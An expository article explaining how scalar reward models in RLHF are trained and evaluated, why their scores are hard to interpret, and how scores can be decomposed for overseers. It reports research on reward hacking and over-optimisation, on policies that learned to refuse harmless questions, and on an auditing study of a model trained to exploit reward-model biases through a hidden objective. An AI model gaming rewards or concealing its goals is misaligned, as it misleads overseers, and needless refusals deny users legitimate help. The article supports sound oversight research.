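# Why scalar reward models are hard to interpret, and how preference scores can be decomposed and explained

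## What a reward model is and what its score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to produce higher-scoring responses. To train the reward model itself, they collect many thousands of comparisons in which people choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and the network learns to predict those choices.

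The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks that are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a tactful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is more tactful. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release and treats it as one part of a training sequence that has since become much longer.

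### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that already follows instructions. First, the model writes two or more responses to a prompt and a person marks which is better. Two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, are called a preference pair. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template for the field, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Every two responses in a ranking formed a pair, so ranking nine responses gave 36 pairs. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for these comparisons.

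The labels can come from people or from an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to evaluate responses. Lambert reprints an early judging prompt with instructions to write a short comparison of two answers, avoid favouring the longer one or the one that comes first, and end with a verdict of A, B or tie. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 project that used both sources, taking its harmlessness labels from a language model and its helpfulness labels from people.

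In the second step, developers fit the reward model to the pairs, so that the chosen response in each pair tends to score above the rejected one. The third step turns the reward model on the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy. The policy writes fresh responses to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each response as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. With x for the prompt and y for the response, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

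average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model as it stood before this step, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without it, training will eventually lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score without improving the quality that the score should measure.

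### One linear layer on top of a language model

Most reward models are themselves converted language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each token, a long list of numbers called an activation. Its last layer ordinarily turns that activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, from which the next token follows. To make a reward model, engineers remove this last layer and put a single linear layer with one output in its place, a replacement that *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) spells out for a small model. The score is then

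r(x, y) = w · h + b

where h is the activation at the last token of the response, w is a learned list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Engineers read off the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only there can the activation reflect the entire prompt and response.

The body of the network does nearly all the computation, and the formula shows only its output, h. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the entries of h, so any information about correctness, tone or length that affects the score must already be in h. Training usually changes the body along with the new layer.

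### What the loss fits

To get from "people preferred this one" to a number, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

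The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose two responses to one prompt score 3.0 and 1.9. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that people would prefer the first response 75% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference, the prediction and the loss unchanged. The constant b in the linear layer therefore cancels out of every comparison, and so would any other quantity that depends on the prompt alone. For example, the model would fit the data equally well if we added 100 to the score of every response to a cooking prompt and subtracted 40 from the score of every response to a tax law prompt.

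Training fits only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so the score has no natural zero, and a score of 3.0 by itself means nothing. The differences are in log-odds. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2.2 to odds of about 9 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

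Even the differences between scores are easy to misread. A large gap means the model assigns a high probability to people picking one response, but they may find it only slightly better. If every labeller slightly prefers the same response, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the gap up just as it would for a strong preference. Meta tried to correct for this in Llama 2 by adding a required margin to the loss, based on how strongly labellers preferred a response. It dropped the margin in Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, the gains had dwindled at larger scale.

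Real scores show how little the absolute level can bear. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, ran one open reward model over three public preference datasets and averaged the results:

| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
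| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The average rejected response in the first dataset scores 16 points higher than the average preferred response in the third. The Arena responses may be better (they are also about eight to thirteen times longer), but we can't conclude that from the training loss, and Chang and colleagues tell readers to compare scores only within a row.

The lack of a meaningful zero mostly doesn't matter in reinforcement learning. GRPO, the algorithm that Amazon's team used, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. But additions to the algorithm can make the zero matter again. Amazon's recipe also penalises overlong responses, but only when their raw score is positive, so an arbitrary zero determines which of them are penalised.

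The same cancellation makes it possible to do without a separate reward model altogether. For the objective with the KL penalty above, the best policy has a known form: it multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the next move, which is to solve this for the reward:

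r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

When the expression for the reward is substituted into the Bradley-Terry loss, its last term cancels, leaving a loss on the policy itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this loss to train the language model directly on preference pairs. A reward is still implicit in the resulting probabilities, but Zhong and colleagues note that such implicit rewards generally do worse at scoring responses than explicit reward models.

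### How benchmarks measure accuracy

Training fits a reward model to the order of responses within a prompt, so benchmarks mostly test that order too. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, covers chat, reasoning and safety. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and guessing gives 50%.

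*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. In the precise instructions domain, a prompt might include the condition "Answer without the letter u", and a small program checks which response obeys it. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model at publication, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model named Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 66.3% on precise instructions.

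One of the six domains tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Its questions, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A policy trained with a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would learn an arbitrary habit.

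Benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide to what happens in training. It measures whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, regardless of which features of the responses produced the ranking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, scores on the first RewardBench had come to correlate negatively with the quality of the policies they produced. RewardBench 2 scores correspond better to later results, especially when developers use the reward model to pick the best of several finished responses. In RLHF, however, Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different base models, whatever the benchmark score. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models that differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks had opposite effects on policy quality, which collapsed in one training run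 even though reward rose steadily in both. Both were generative reward models, which write an assessment before the verdict.

### Where scalar reward models stand in 2026

Developers of the leading closed models have not published full details of their training, so most public information comes from companies that release their models' weights. In these companies' reports, scalar reward models are used for much less than before. Automatic checks have replaced them in the largest share of their former uses, testing whether an answer matches the reference, code passes its tests, or output has the required format. These rules need no learned parameters and give the same result every time, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that they work only where there is an unambiguous right answer. Companies have been extending them to more kinds of tasks. NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3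 Ultra* (2026), describes a single stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics and code.

For open-ended tasks, several laboratories now prefer a language model that writes out a judgment, often guided by a rubric (a list of written criteria). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek says it stopped using scalar reward models and scored hard-to-verify tasks with a generative reward model and rubric-guided data. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports using automatic checkers for verifiable tasks, a generative model that compares each response with a fixed reference for the rest, and a rubric-based judge for research reports.

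The usual reason for choosing a generative reward model over a scalar one is reward hacking. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA justifies its generative reward model by citing several papers in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. The benchmark evidence is more mixed, and Lambert reports that generative models still tend to score below scalar ones on reward-model tests. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

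Learned reward models remain in use partly because scalar scoring is efficient and steady. *GLM-5* (Zhipu AI, 2026) combines rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which are learned models that score a finished response. It reports that the outcome models give a low-variance signal and make training efficient, but that policies exploit superficial patterns in them more easily.

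Chang and colleagues at Amazon also kept a Bradley-Terry model, but used it only in the last of eight training stages so that the policy would have less time to exploit it. That stage raised the policy's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. They left out prompts with complex instructions or multi-step tool use after finding that the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response had met the constraints.

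## Why a single score hides its reasons, and why overseers need them

A response can earn a reward of 3.0 by being correct, by following the prompt's constraints or simply by being long, and the score doesn't show which. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of training methods that use rewards, attributes the popularity of scalar rewards to their simplicity and their fit with reinforcement learning, and names poor interpretability as one of their limitations.

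The reasons behind a score can get lost in four ways. Combining several qualities into one number hides how much each contributed. Several explanations can fit the same preference data equally well. Training pools the choices of people who judge by different standards. Finally, the network spreads its computation over many internal parts, none of which has to match a reason a person would give.

### Where the reasons get lost

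Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to correctness and safety. A response rated 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for safety scores 0.5, and so does one rated 0.1 for correctness and 0.9 for safety. Reinforcement learning will then push the policy equally hard towards the accurate but dangerous answer and the harmless but wrong one. Someone who sees only the 0.5 can't tell which response received it, even if they know the weights.

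Most reward models have no separate ratings to add. Training has to infer what people value from preference pairs, which record the winner and leave out why it won. Imagine a dataset in which the preferred response is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer than its rival, and let the score be a weighted sum of accuracy and length. Three very different sets of weights fit this dataset equally well, but they disagree about a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter:

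| Weights (accuracy, length) | Gap on the training pairs | Gap when the more accurate response is shorter | Predicted chance that people prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | +2 | 88% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 50% |

The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so adding more pairs of this kind would not determine each weight separately. To do that, developers would need pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter.

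Real responses differ in far more than two ways. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model name fifteen dimensions on which chatbot responses differ. Those dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between responses, measured in a language model's numerical representations of the text. They also give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes first in the alphabet, but the standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible causes.

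Labellers also have reasons that never reach the reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input. Its example is a chatbot for college applicants whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points per user. But the Bradley-Terry model gives every comparison equal weight, however much the user stands to gain or lose. Since 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, the model scores the response that mentions it 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't.

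Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of beating another response:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

This ranking agrees with average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Hidden context doesn't do this in general, and they proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Labellers who know how their votes count can also gain by misreporting what they want.

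The same paper shows the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. For half of the comparisons, people were asked to choose the more helpful response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. The combined model's scores did not indicate which standard had determined the result in a given case.

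Some of the lost information can be recovered. Models trained to output a range of possible scores for each response gave wider ranges on the combined data, where the two standards conflict. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut one model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. Overseers can infer from a wide range that labellers' standards diverge on a response, but not what those standards are.

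Even with perfect labels, the network itself would be hard to interpret. The final layer computes w · h + b, where h is a running total to which every layer adds two contributions. The score of a 32-layer model therefore splits exactly into 65 terms and a constant. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the parts with large terms are the ones that matter in two open reward models with 8 billion parameters. The test swapped one part's activations between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how far the score moved. The average rank correlation between the size of a part's term and the movement it produced was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Splitting the score correctly into its parts therefore does not necessarily show what drives it, partly because later layers respond to any change in earlier ones.

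### The argument for giving overseers the reasons

By overseers we mean the people responsible for checking what a language model learns in training. The argument that they need more than a score runs as follows:

1. Training optimises the policy against the score.
2. Optimisation amplifies the score's errors.
3. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs doesn't reveal which reasons the reward model has learned.
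4. So overseers need to know the reasons.

The opening premise is true of RLHF by definition, although it applies to a smaller share of training now that laboratories use automatic checkers for many tasks. The claims about amplification and accuracy are empirical.

### Over-optimisation

Researchers saw optimisation amplify a reward model's errors before RLHF was used on language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which a new agent was trained against a frozen reward model. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its true game score fell sharply.

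Measuring the effect precisely with human judges would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

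The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly errors reduce them. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the chosen responses are worse than those of the untrained policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000.

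The fall in the gold score matters because ordinary noise would not produce it. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score then selects partly for noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise causes the fall. One possible cause is a feature, such as length in the example with the three sets of weights, that accompanies quality in the training pairs but not in the responses that optimisation produces.

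Developers can try to reduce the errors by collecting more comparisons, but the returns diminish steeply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

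where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. To double a limit that depends on √log M, developers would have to raise the number of comparisons roughly to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion.

They then repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew as √log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns.

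The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The claim that optimisation amplifies errors is therefore well supported, with two qualifications. The gold judges in these experiments were also models and may miss some of the same flaws as the proxies, so people might see quality start to decline earlier or later than the gold scores indicate. And moderate optimisation against a flawed score does help, as Amazon found when it kept its reward model for the last stage of training. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score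 attainable at a given distance from the starting policy, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

### Length bias

Length is the best-documented case of a reward model learning the wrong reason. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) ran RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered from web sources, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made labels). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to responses close to a target length.

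| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
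| The same after balancing the training pairs by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Language models judged the comparisons and may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers than the length-only reward did, yet these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively.

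The training pairs had only a moderate bias towards length, with the longer response preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues traced the stronger bias in the scores to what happened during training. The reward models learned little from most pairs and gave both responses nearly the same score. When they scored the two responses far apart, they mostly favoured the longer one, including in pairs where people had chosen the shorter one.

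Balancing the data by length worked on Stack. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the model it started from and beat the standard RLHF policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and score, but the reward model was barely better than guessing, at 52.6% accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation remained. Developers have since moved on from these models and datasets, and many now control for length. Still, the researchers knew which bias they were looking for, and balancing the data did not reliably remove it from the scores.

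### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs held out from training. If those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, the check can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on that source. In the example with accuracy and length, all three sets of weights would get every held-out pair right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes the same point about machine learning in general, that predictions on held-out samples can't distinguish between functions that are all close to optimal on the distribution the samples came from. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates the problem for questions about images, with models that give similar answers but rely on different visual features.

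Reward models behave the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on data like their training data but whose scores diverged on other data. Two reward models from separate pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Optimising against different reward models would therefore produce different policies, and this difference could not be predicted from the models' accuracy figures.

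Benchmarks with new prompts are a stronger check, but even RewardBench 2 accuracy is only a rough signal of policy quality, and only among the weakest reward models. Malik and colleagues found little difference among the policies produced with reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5.

A reward model can rank responses sensibly for a bad reason. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly for harmlessness on HH-RLHF prompts began refusing innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while a second reward model not used in training scored them negatively. The two models did not conflict on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is correct. "Refuse" and "avoid harm" lead to the same choices on such prompts, so a held-out test containing only harmful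 prompts would not have exposed the difference.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

If accuracy doesn't reveal what a reward model has learned, researchers can look at what it scores highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama models.

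The results differed widely, even between two models from the same developer. The Gemma-based model scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, and slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, followed closely by "love" and "life", and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were code fragments. Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma model's lowest scores reflect training for harmlessness, while the Llama model's reflect training for helpfulness.

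Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" and "blacks". In another search, for low-scoring answers two or three tokens long, "Jews" appeared both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A low score is right for the second question, but low scores on both suggest that the model penalises mention of the group whatever the answer says about it. Christian and colleagues think such words may appear too often in rejected responses, but the developers have published too little about their training data to check.

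When the prompt asked for the best thing, scores separated positive words from one another more finely than negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only in five of the ten models. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions and many scored badly on both, so "worst" was not simply the opposite of "best". Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". After adjusting for how positive the words are, this still held in two models for "best" and eight for "worst".

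To compare the scores with human opinion, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it about 6,591st. One model ranked "Sports bra" first, and five ranked "Unconditional love" first.

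The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and one-word answers are unlike most of what a policy writes. The study also did not train a policy to see whether these biases carry over. Still, nine of the ten models were in the leaderboard's top twenty. Developers choosing by benchmark rank would have had no sign that one of these models favours freedom and another favours love, or that a group's name alone can lower a score.

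### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which tested whether the contrast comes from the language models on which developers build reward models. They used words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "friends" and "love"). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

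Gemma and Llama showed the same difference before anyone turned them into reward models. As in DPO, the difference between two models' log-probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, and here it is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Of all one-token answers, "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested.

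To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Using more data reduced it further, and with around 100,000 preference pairs it mostly disappeared. Reward models built on a third family of base models, Qwen, still differed from both after the same amount of data. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed from each other after more than 630,000 training pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve features of the base model.

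These results help explain why a reward model learns one interpretation of the preference data when several fit. It starts from a language model that already associates some words more strongly with "greatest", and training doesn't push it to change those associations where the comparisons don't contradict them. Developers who choose a base model for its performance are therefore also choosing some of the reward model's values.

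### Would behavioural tests be enough?

A sceptic can accept the points about amplification and accuracy and still argue that overseers don't need the reasons behind a score. Researchers discovered the length bias, the reward for refusals and the low scores for minority groups by feeding in responses and reading the scores, without explaining how the model computed them. Such tests are easy to run and measure the behaviour that matters. Overseers can also change only one quality of a response and see whether the score changes. Developers can have people label the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model during RLHF, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists among recent developments.

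There are too many possible answers to test a reward model on all of them. Scoring every one-token answer is feasible, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and real responses run to hundreds of tokens. Someone therefore has to choose which longer answers to test. Labelling fresh responses catches an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and only if the labellers notice it.

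*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that offers some evidence on what auditors need. The researchers deliberately gave a language model a known flaw. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Its flaw was therefore a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, rather than a set of separate bad habits.

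Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three identified the hidden objective. Their methods included searches of the training data, behavioural attacks and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activations as features that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

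This is weak evidence against relying on behavioural tests alone. Only one team was limited to such tests, and the others had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which kind of access made the difference. The teams also audited a policy with planted biases, and a reward model with unknown biases may be easier or harder to audit.

Overseers strictly need only to predict how the reward model will score responses that the policy has yet to write. Behavioural tests let them do this for any quality that someone has thought to test, so it is too strong to say that overseers always need the reasons behind a score. Explanations would add most when nobody has a suspicion to test, but they would only suggest what to look for, and overseers would still need a behavioural test to confirm it.

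### Is a single number easier to explain?

The other objection is that scalar reward models are comparatively easy to interpret. A language model outputs probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while a reward model outputs one number for the whole response. Nadaf adds that preference pairs contain a built-in comparison, and that the weights w of the final layer give researchers a fixed direction along which to measure activity inside the network. The search through whole vocabularies supports this view, because each answer had a single score and the answers were simple to rank. When Christian and colleagues tried ranking answers by the probabilities of fine-tuned language models, common words such as "The" and "A" took many of the top places.

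Having a single output helps mainly with describing which responses score highly. It may even make it harder to find the parts of the network responsible. Nadaf found a sharper disagreement between the exact terms of the score and the effects of swapping activations than researchers usually see in language models. The tentative explanation is that many internal routes can lead to the same number, so when researchers disturb one, the others can compensate.

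## What it means to decompose or explain a score

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 4 to an answer about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. A decomposition splits this score into parts and gives the rule that combines them, for example 3 for accuracy plus 1 for tone. An attribution is the amount of the score due to one factor, such as the 3 points for accuracy. An explanation is any account of how the score came about. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as narrower than explanation, which can also be a similar example, a rule, or a change that would have altered the score.

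*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) cites a definition on which an explanation answers how a system arrived at its prediction, while a justification answers why we should believe it. The fact that the dose matches the one on the packet is a justification for the score. A sound justification may have nothing to do with what produced the score, so it can't reveal a bad reason behind a good score. For example, the dose may match the packet even if the reward model gave the answer a 4 for its length.

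### Rewards that come as a sum

Researchers first decomposed rewards to explain the choices of reinforcement-learning agents, such as programs that play games. The designer of a game often builds the reward from several kinds of event, and the agent receives only the total. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that some earlier work had kept the kinds separate, but only to speed up learning. In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, proposed showing them to people. The total reward for taking action a in situation s is

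R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

where c runs over the types of reward. Agents of this kind choose the action with the highest expected future reward, and that quantity is also a sum over the types.

Erwig and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects fruit on a grid and may be struck by lightning. Without reward types, the only answer to "Why did it go right and not up?" is that going right has the higher predicted reward. With a type for each fruit and one for lightning, we can subtract the predictions for one action from those for the other, type by type. Going right was worse on four types, by 0.20 in total, but its three largest advantages came to 0.22, enough to outweigh them. Erwig and colleagues call the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages a minimal sufficient explanation. In most comparisons, this set contained a single type.

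Decomposing a reward can reveal which parts of it drive an agent's choices, which the total doesn't show. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with 100 points for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. The game also has shaping rewards, small extra rewards for things like low speed that help the agent learn. The agent landed reliably, but the decomposition showed, to the researchers' surprise, that the shaping rewards determined almost all of its choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

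A reward model for language is simpler in one respect because it scores a finished response, with no future rewards involved. But its score isn't defined as a sum, so researchers have to propose the parts and then show that they chose the right ones.

### What to ask of a decomposition

There are four properties we might want:

1. The parts account for the whole, so that combining them by the stated rule gives the score.
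2. Each part measures what its label names.
3. Changing a part changes the score by the stated amount.
4. People can use the parts to predict the scores of new responses.

A decomposition can have some of these properties and lack others. Juozapaitis and colleagues give an example using the hybrid reward architecture, an earlier method that learns a prediction for each reward type and picks the action with the highest sum. In a small grid game, their agent stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The "gold" part of the prediction caused this because the method computes it as if the agent would go on to pursue only gold. Taking the treasure ended the game, so the predictions for all other actions included extra gold that the agent never collected. The parts added up exactly to the totals that determined the agent's choices, and inspecting them exposed the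 fault, but the gold part did not measure the gold the agent would get. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that a different learning rule, which computes every part for the action with the best total, converges to the correct parts when the game is small enough to store a value for every situation and action.

### An exact sum can be uninformative

In the final layer's formula, w · h + b, suppose that the activation h has only two entries, with h = (3, 1), w = (1, 1) and b = 0. The score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, which splits into 3 and 1. But the entries of h are just coordinates, and we can describe the same point using different axes:

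| Axes | h | w | Parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (2.83, −1.41) | (1.41, 0) | 4 + 0 | 4 |

Other angles give other splits, with a first part anywhere from about −0.24 to 4.24. All of them are exact.

The split into 4 and 0 is especially uninformative because the first rotated axis points in the same direction as w. Any reward model with a linear final layer has such an axis, and it accounts for the whole score of every response apart from the constant b, so giving that axis as the reason for the score just restates the score.

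Such an axis can still be a useful starting point. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) explain why a classifier chose one label over another. They keep only the component of h that separates the two labels and discard the rest, which supports both equally. This doesn't show what the remaining component responds to, so they also mask words in the input, or remove information about a concept from h, and measure how the choice changes.

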